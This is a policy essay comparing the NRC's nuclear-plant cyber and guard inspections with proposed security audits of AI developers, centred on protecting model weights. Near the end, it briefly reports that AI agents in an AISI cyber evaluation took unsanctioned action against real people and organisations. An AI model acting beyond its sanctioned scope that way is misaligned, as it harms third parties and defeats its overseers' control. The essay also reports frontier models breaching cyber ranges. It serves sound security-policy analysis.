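Inspectors can find devices missing from the list by starting with equipment in the plant and checking whether it is listed. If a plant had listed 1,000 devices and missed 23, the number inspectors found at Pilgrim, a random sample of 30 devices from the plant would include a missed one about half the time. In practice, inspectors can't sample at random from equipment nobody has catalogued, but they can open cabinets and ask about everything inside. The methods in Duggan for finding connected equipment would also help, but an isolated instrument sends nothing over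 a network, so only a walkdown is likely to find it.

The inventory also depends on judgement. A plant may have recorded a device and decided that it was not critical. Checking that decision requires someone who understands what the device does in an emergency, and sampling from the critical list is no substitute.

### How the NRC tests guards

The NRC checks physical security differently, by having mock attackers try to defeat the guards. As of 2025, it runs these force-on-force exercises at each site every three years, in two phases. Inspectors first tour the site, count the defenders, study their positions and talk through possible attacks using a model of the plant. They then use advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command to write attack scenarios that target suspected weaknesses.

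In the second phase, the mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards takes part while another keeps protecting the plant. Electronic equipment simulates gunfire. In its report to Congress, the NRC calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation of a site's protective strategy short of an actual attack.

The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025 at 17 power plants and one fuel facility:

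| Result | What it means | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise itself | 0 |

The three disappointing results came at sites that had NRC-approved security plans and had just been through briefings, walkdowns and table-top drills. The walkdowns may well have pointed to the weaknesses, since inspectors use them to design the attacks, but an exercise was needed to show whether the guards could cope with an attack.

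From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year, and all led to Green findings. A site can fail a realistic test of its guards and receive the same grade as a site that failed to apply a cyber security control, so a Green finding is not evidence that an attack would have failed.

In the exercises, the attackers stay within the design basis threat and try only one or two plans. A real group could be larger or think of a different plan. The exercises may also overlook hacking. Clem, Urias and colleagues wrote in *Emulytics for Cyber-Enabled Physical Attack Scenarios* (2015) that the nuclear security community judged guards, alarms and barriers by methods that assumed the network connecting them was isolated, working and not a target. An exercise based on that assumption can't show how guards would perform if hackers switched off their alarms.

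The NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself. Inspections have until now included two NRC-run exercises, but after the 2026–2028 cycle the agency expects to observe just one, run by the licensee. It wants licensees to find more of their own deficiencies. Licensees know their sites best, so this could work if they test their plans harder than an outsider would. But a licensee can also, without any dishonesty, design an attack its guards have practised against. The NRC will also have fewer chances to see a failure. If a site's guards would fail one exercise in five, the NRC would see at least one failure 36 percent of the time with two independent exercises, and 20 percent of the time with one.

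### Why nobody attacks a running control system

A plant cannot hold the same kind of exercise for its computers. Guards can fire simulated shots, but a tester who sends a stop command to a pump controller is sending a real command that can stop the pump. The plant can put a second group of guards on duty during an exercise, but it may not have a spare control system to run the reactor.

Even gentle tests have caused damage. Duggan gives three cases from other industries. In one, a tester ran a "ping sweep", which sends a short message to every address on a network to see what replies. A nine-foot robotic arm whose controller was on standby swung about 180 degrees, and the person in the room happened to be out of reach. A similar sweep at a chip factory, meant only to take inventory, froze a production system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's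 office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, and the company could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Control systems are fragile in this way partly because companies keep them for so long. Their processors may be generations old and their networks slow, so a burst of test messages can overwhelm them. Their software may also contain errors that never show up in normal use, because no other part of the system sends the messages a scanner sends. This is a reason to worry about real attackers as well as a reason not to test on live equipment. For each step of an ordinary test, Duggan suggests something safer:

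| What the tester wants to know | Usual method on an office network | Safer method for a control system |
|---|---|---|
| What is connected? | Send a message to every address | Read switch and router settings, trace wires, listen to existing traffic |
| What programs on a device accept connections? | Probe it over the network | Check on the device itself, or probe a duplicate |
| Do those programs have known flaws? | Run an automated scanner | Look up the software version in a public catalogue, or scan a duplicate |

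Listening to existing traffic, sometimes called passive monitoring, is the safest way to watch a real network for long periods, but it carries some risk. Stouffer and colleagues note that some ways of copying traffic to a monitor can slow the control system, and they recommend testing sensors extensively before installing them. Passive monitoring also captures only the traffic that happens to occur. It might reveal that the pump controller accepts unencrypted commands, but not how it would respond to a malicious one.

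Testers can answer that question for a single device in a laboratory, without risking the plant's cooling water. They could load altered software onto a duplicate of the pump controller and see whether it still reported a normal flow. They could also try to send data backwards through a spare diode.

To find out whether several defences work together, testers need a replica of the whole system. Clem and colleagues, also at Sandia, built one for physical security systems because Sandia's adversarial testing teams were not allowed to connect to operating high-consequence systems. Sandia already had a test site with real sensors, cameras, access controls and operator stations, arranged as they would be at a working facility. The team attacked this site and began building a software copy from virtual computers and imitation devices, so that later experiments would need less hardware.

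The team found real weaknesses at the test site and used them to defeat its access controls, without changing any settings to make the attack easier. An inspector with a list of sensors and locks could have confirmed that everything was present and still missed the weaknesses. The result does not show how common such weaknesses are at working facilities, and the team said the breadth of the problem was still unknown.

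At the end of the first year, the software copy did not include the wired communications between the sensors and their controller, or the exact behaviour of each model of sensor. Testers could not use the copy to try attacks on either, even though such attacks could succeed at a real site. A nuclear plant's replica would have similar gaps, and would become less accurate whenever staff changed the plant without updating the replica.

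Realistic testing therefore needs ordinary inspection to support it. A test shows only how the replica behaves, so somebody still has to compare the replica with the plant's network diagrams, settings and cabinets. An error in the plant's inventory will probably appear in the replica too. The NRC's optional test on a virtual network depends on this comparison.

Live testing is sometimes possible. Stouffer and colleagues accept penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, if these will not harm the working system. A planned shutdown is a better time than full-power operation, although the fuel still needs cooling and many safety systems must stay available. Duggan advises having staff ready to take manual control. Testers can also attack only the office side of the diode, which would show how far a hacker could get before reaching the plant's strongest barrier.

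### The 2017 intrusions and the incident record

No hacker is publicly known to have compromised a safety system at an American nuclear plant, and a defender of the present system might argue that this shows it has worked. The closest publicly known case was in 2017, when hackers broke into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas.

The Department of Justice later charged three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service over a campaign that included this intrusion. They are presumed innocent unless convicted. According to the indictment, the campaign targeted more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organisations, including the NRC, with deceptive emails between 2014 and 2017. CyberScoop reported that some emails to engineers carried malware in fake résumés.

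The compromised computers at Wolf Creek were not directly connected to control equipment. Power Magazine cited officials who said that the hackers had been looking at material such as personnel files and business information, and that there was no evidence they could control or disrupt power systems. Lincoln Daily News reported at the time that the NRC had received no notification of a cyber event affecting a plant's critical systems.

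This is mildly encouraging. The Justice Department said the hackers typically used their first foothold to break into more of a victim's computers, but they are not known to have reached Wolf Creek's control systems. That is consistent with isolation having worked, but also with the hackers never having tried to cross into the plant. *Cyberattacks on Nuclear Power Plants*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, said it was unclear whether they wanted to scout or to prepare some kind of sabotage. The office network's security does not reflect well or badly on the NRC's inspections, because the rule does not cover that network.

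The intrusion could have been harmful even if it went no further. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Lincoln Daily News that the biggest danger from hackers might be the theft of plant designs and work schedules that could help someone plan a physical attack.

The absence of known compromises is weak evidence that plants are well protected, because the public hears of a compromise only if a capable attacker tries and somebody notices and discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that the plants are equally likely to be well or poorly protected, and that well-protected plants are never compromised. If they are poorly protected, suppose there was a 20 percent chance that a capable attacker made a serious attempt and succeeded, and a 50 percent chance that the public would have learned of it. The public record would then have a 90 percent chance of being clean even with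 poor protection, so a clean record should raise confidence that the plants are well protected only from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

The evidence would be stronger with other numbers, but the public has little basis for choosing them. The lack of reports under the NRC's cyber notification rule does not help with that choice because, according to the NRC, licensees report through older channels instead.

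An attack on a foreign oil refinery, also in 2017, shows why such tampering might go unnoticed. According to a separate indictment described by the Department of Justice, an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others installed malware known as Triton on the refinery's safety system. They designed it to let the equipment run unsafely while appearing normal. It came to light because it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. If the malware had worked as intended, operators might have seen nothing wrong until they needed the safety system, and inspectors on a walkdown would have seen the right equipment in the right cabinet, with a normal display.

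### The case for compliance inspection

Compliance inspections are still useful, and the strongest evidence for this is that they keep finding deficiencies. The 339 that the NRC Office of the Inspector General counted came from plants that knew inspectors were coming and had already been through full-implementation inspections. Some were probably trivial, but without inspections many would have remained until the licensee or an attacker noticed them.

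Ordinary gaps also matter against sophisticated attackers, who often don't need new techniques. In the campaign that reached Wolf Creek, a state intelligence service allegedly exploited publicly known software flaws to take over websites that energy engineers visited. Those websites did not belong to nuclear plants, but inspectors address the same kind of weakness when they ask whether a plant has fixed its known flaws.

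Inspection also forces a plant to find out which devices it has. A list of 1,000 devices may contain mistakes, but without a list the plant cannot decide which devices to protect, notice an unfamiliar one or build a replica for testing attacks. Before the NRC required these lists, licensees had less reason to find out which small controllers their safety systems depended on.

Knowing that an inspector will ask about security routines can also help keep them from lapsing when staff leave or budgets tighten, as when a monthly check slips to every two months. The NRC labels many deficiencies with a contributing organisational factor, such as training, documentation, resources or failure to follow procedures. A penetration test may show that an old password still works, but an inspector who interviews the department is more likely to learn that the person who used to remove old accounts left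 last year and nobody took over.

Experience with the electricity grid's compulsory standards supports the same conclusion. Rebecca Slayton, who also criticised how auditors enforced the standards, told E&E News that they had set a minimum level of security at organisations that might not have had one. Marty Edwards, who had led a team of control-system security specialists at the Department of Homeland Security, said the standards had made a difference, at least by raising awareness. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but Slayton had no obvious reason to overstate the standards' benefits.

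A penetration test can also give false comfort. If skilled attackers spend two weeks on a replica and fail, they have shown only that it resisted those people and their methods for that long. They may have missed an easy route that a routine check of user accounts would have caught. If they succeed, the plant will fix the route they used, but inspectors are better placed to check whether the same mistake exists on the plant's other devices.

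## What this suggests for auditing security at AI companies

Mandatory audits of AI developers in the United States are roughly where nuclear cyber inspections were in 2009, when the rule existed but no inspector had yet applied it. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

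### What the law requires so far

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of AI companies. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets these criteria, each company must also hire an independent third party to audit it every year.

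California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require similar frameworks but no audit. The law firm Akerman noted that neither state had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. All three laws require companies to describe how they secure their weights, but none sets a required level of security.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed a voluntary federal accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in early December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Chinese news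 site IT之家 (2026), in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, added that the "critical areas" for the new controls were still not fully defined. The companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before they finish writing the standards.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. Evaluators could test a model's abilities well without checking whether someone could steal it.

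### An audit against the company's own promises

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, details the audit's terms. It requires a company's framework to cover its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against people inside and outside the company. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers use over the internet, since the files stay with the company.

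The company must comply with its framework, and the auditor must report whether it has "substantially complied" with the bill. The auditor should therefore check the security of model weights, but against the company's own description. The company must also say how it incorporates national and international standards, but the bill does not name any.

Nuclear licensees write their own plans too, but with more outside control:

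| | Nuclear plants | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | The licensee, nearly always from an industry template | The company |
| Who approves it | The NRC | Nobody |
| Which attacker it must stop | The NRC's design basis threat | Not defined |
| Who checks compliance | Government inspectors, with a contractor | A third party the company hires |
| How often | Every three years | Every year |

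A company that promised little could therefore pass its audit without doing much. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audits as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. That would be progress, but a process that works as intended can still fail to stop a capable attacker.

### Proposals for an outside standard

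Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by AVERI and co-authors, proposes that auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify companies' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover information security.

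*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels defined by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations. Google DeepMind used these levels in its 2025 safety framework to describe how well it should protect increasingly dangerous models.

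The two scales measure different things, and an audit could use both. For example, the auditor might report that a company can probably stop a criminal gang but not a state intelligence service, and that this judgment is based on a short visit. This would be much more informative than "substantially complied".

### Where the comparison with a plant fails

A data diode that lets data out but not in helps protect a plant from sabotage. A thief, however, wants data to flow out, and an AI company cannot block outgoing data because it has to send answers to its customers.

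An AI company can make its model's weights harder to steal by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them, because the weights are much larger than the answers the model sends to users. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them through that connection would take 23 days, which would give staff time to notice. A busy service would need a higher limit, which would weaken the protection.

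Another difference is that the NRC gives plants credit for spare equipment. It grades a weakness in one of two backup pumps Green if the other pump can still do the job. But a second copy of a model's weights gives a thief another place to steal them from, and one stolen copy is enough. An auditor who used the NRC's grading method at an AI company would therefore underrate many weaknesses.

Plants also change slowly. NRC inspectors begin with what has changed since their last visit, which may be only a few controllers. An AI company may change the software around its model weights many times a day, so a description of the system can be out of date by the time an auditor reads it.

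### Deadlines in stages

The interim milestones are probably the part of the nuclear programme most worth copying. They set one early date for basic protection at every plant, while the dates for full implementation kept slipping.

An equivalent for AI companies might be a single deadline for locating every copy of their model weights, restricting who can move them and limiting outgoing network traffic. The rest of the framework could come later.

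The nuclear timetable would be far too slow for AI companies. Twelve years passed between the rule and the last full-implementation inspection. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

The value of a stolen model also falls over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a security deadline 18 months away will mostly protect models that do not exist yet and do little for the ones companies hold today.

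Extensions for AI companies also need a different test. The NRC reasonably gave Vermont Yankee more time because a closed reactor becomes less dangerous as its fuel cools. An AI company's plan to retire a model would not justify an extension in the same way, because a stolen copy would work just as well after the company switched off its own.

### Finding every copy

An auditor who accepts an AI company's list of where its model weights are stored could miss copies, just as Pilgrim's list left out 23 critical devices. Copies may be on training machines, customer-facing servers at a cloud provider, in backups and in researchers' experiments.

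The auditor's job is easier in one way, because a company can search its storage automatically for very large files, whereas finding an isolated instrument in a plant may require opening the cabinet. The auditor could run the search, or compare the company's list with records from the cloud provider, which has less reason to leave anything out.

Software can also check settings across a whole system, whereas a nuclear inspector could examine only a sample. In July 2026 AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration errors on its own research platform. An auditor could do something similar, but finding no errors would mean little without evidence of how many the method misses.

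The list will not stay correct, since a researcher may make a new copy the day after the audit. The auditor should therefore also test how the company finds copies, perhaps by putting a harmless file that looks like a set of weights where weights should not be and timing how long staff take to find it.

### Saying in advance what counts as failure

NRC inspectors and licensees still disagree about what the security controls require, 17 years after the rule. Unclear criteria would do more damage under the Illinois system, because the company chooses its auditor and can presumably choose another the following year. NRC inspectors, by contrast, work for one agency and take their findings to a common forum. The Illinois General Assembly barred auditors and companies from having a financial interest in each other and banned payments that depend on the audit's result, but neither rule stops a company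 from looking for the auditor who interprets "substantially" most leniently.

The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors settled theirs over generations, and auditors of model weight security have not had that long. Publishing the criteria before the first audits would help honest companies prepare and make lenient auditors easier to spot.

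A company has good reason to keep its security settings secret, because they could help attackers, but much less reason to object to publishing the results it must achieve. An attacker would learn little about a company's methods from a criterion such as "Nobody acting alone can copy the weights, and staff respond to any attempt within ten minutes." Criteria like this should also last longer than a list of approved products.

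### Who does the auditing

Many of the NRC's cyber inspectors are new to the work, and they rely on contractors for specialist help. AI auditing has far fewer sites to cover, which makes it easier to staff. The NRC plans 19 inspections a year at 70 hours each, or 1,330 hours on site. Divided among the accord's six companies, that time would give each more than 220 hours a year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier labs to assess, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. It also warns that mandatory testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allows. The nuclear record supports the warning more clearly than the argument for government-run assessment, since the NRC is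 a government agency and still depended on contractors.

A compromise is to license private auditors. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026, would have the government license and oversee the auditors that developers hire, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing could also address a gap in the Illinois bill, which requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the *safety* of frontier models. Auditors with that experience may understand how a model might deceive its developer but know little about defending a network.

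Pay is a bigger problem for auditing AI companies than for inspecting nuclear plants, because the best candidates can earn more at the companies they would audit. The auditing firm would also become a target for hackers, because it would hold detailed descriptions of several AI companies' defences. The Illinois bill lets companies restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. These restrictions are sensible, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend an unwelcome finding later.

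### Tests instead of descriptions

The NRC's compulsory mock armed attacks have exposed real failures at nuclear plants, but no plant is publicly known to have used the agency's optional simulated cyber attack. Important tests of AI companies' security should therefore probably be compulsory.

The Illinois bill gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but does not expressly let them test anything. An auditor could read a company's rule that two people must approve any copying of the model weights, and interview both of them, without finding out whether one person could copy the weights alone.

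AI companies have less excuse than nuclear plants for avoiding simulated attacks on their live systems. A stray message to a plant's pump controller can stop the cooling water, whereas a mistake during a test at an AI company is more likely to interrupt a service. An AI company could put a dummy file the same size as its model weights behind the same protections and pay testers to try to steal it. It could also build a replica of its systems for testing more easily than a plant can, because it can install the same software on spare machines.

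The tests would still need limits. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Auditors who use AI agents as testers will need to contain them, and should begin testing well away from the real model weights.

### Leniency with an end date

The NRC's leniency towards early good-faith violations was fair at the time, but the public accounts give no end date for it. AI companies and their auditors will make honest mistakes in the first year too. Before the first audit, a regulator could announce that it will not penalise problems a company reports and fixes within a fixed period. The promise should expire on a stated date and exclude problems that an earlier audit found.

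Even the full penalties in Illinois are modest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It would matter even less to a larger company, so the audit's main effect may come through publicity.

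Heavier fines could discourage companies from making ambitious promises, as penalties in grid audits may have done. A minimum level of weight security, set by someone other than the company, would allow heavier fines for falling below it without punishing companies that aimed higher.

### What the public would see

Illinois would require more public disclosure about each AI company than the NRC provides about each nuclear plant. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must describe and justify what it removed. For a nuclear plant, the public gets only a cover letter and a national total that includes the plant's results.

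National totals also make less sense for six companies than for 55 plants. If a regulator announced that one AI company had failed, reporters would soon work out which one. It may be better to publish a company's grade at once and describe the weakness only after the company has fixed it.

The rules for reporting thefts are weaker. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Other clauses cover harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model. A company that discovered a theft might therefore not have to report it until someone used the stolen model to cause harm. If the final law works the same way, a clean incident record will be very weak evidence that nobody has taken the weights.

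### How long an audit stays current

The NRC moved from cyber security inspections every two years to every three because it thought plants' programmes had matured. But an audit also goes out of date when attackers improve, even if the company changes nothing, and AI is now helping attackers improve quickly.

AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*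 (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that either model could steal weights from an AI company with an alert security team, but it does show that a model's successors could breach a network every time even if that model could not.

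The safeguards will matter less as open models catch up. If those models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with similar ability could be released between about March and June 2027, before the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. People could then download it and remove any safeguards it has.

Longer trends point the same way. AISI also measures how long a cyber task a model can finish on its own. By its February 2026 estimate, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with eight months in its estimate the previous November. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become between audits if either rate continued:

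| Time between audits | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | About 200 times |

These estimates don't predict how many attacks will succeed. Task length is only a rough measure of ability, defenders can use the same models, and a trend observed for little more than a year may not continue for three. But even on the slower estimate, a three-year-old audit would describe how well a company could resist attackers whose abilities were very different from those of the attackers it now faces.

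Annual audits are better, and the Great American AI Act would have required one every six months (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act*, 2026). No fixed interval is ideal, though, because AI capabilities do not advance on a schedule. AISI had expected its hardest cyber range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

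Some parts of an audit could happen more often than others. Staff training and supplier management change slowly enough for a yearly review. Software could check access to the weights every day and send the results to the auditor. The company could repeat the attempted theft of the dummy file whenever it trained a much more capable model, moved its weights to a new provider or learned of a jump in attackers' abilities like the one in December. This would cost more than a yearly visit, but it would catch changes that the visit would miss.

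### Paperwork without protection

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect nuclear-style audits to produce mostly documents. Plants had to assess even fax machines and calculators. AI companies' security engineers are scarce, and explaining controls to auditors takes time they could spend improving them. The Illinois bill partly supports this concern, because it requires the auditor's report to assess internal controls in detail, including the role of senior staff, but does not require it to describe any attempts to break in.

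Attackers still rely heavily on ordinary neglect, which audits are good at finding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing risk on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Forgotten accounts and unfixed flaws were less dangerous when finding them took a skilled person. If AI can search for them continuously and at low cost, checking the basics becomes more valuable.

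This reply has a limit, because models solved AISI's hardest range even though its designers had considered likely threats and reviewers had examined its security. A company could pass every check of the basics and still lose its weights to an attacker as capable as those models. Audits therefore need realistic tests as well as document reviews.

The paperwork should also be easier to limit than it was at the plants, because an AI company can start from one kind of asset, its model weights, and document only the copies and the ways someone could reach them. It should not cut the list further. The nuclear industry once asked the NRC to leave out devices that could not cause a disaster by themselves, but the AI equivalents, such as an engineer's laptop or a contractor's account, are where a thief would probably begin.
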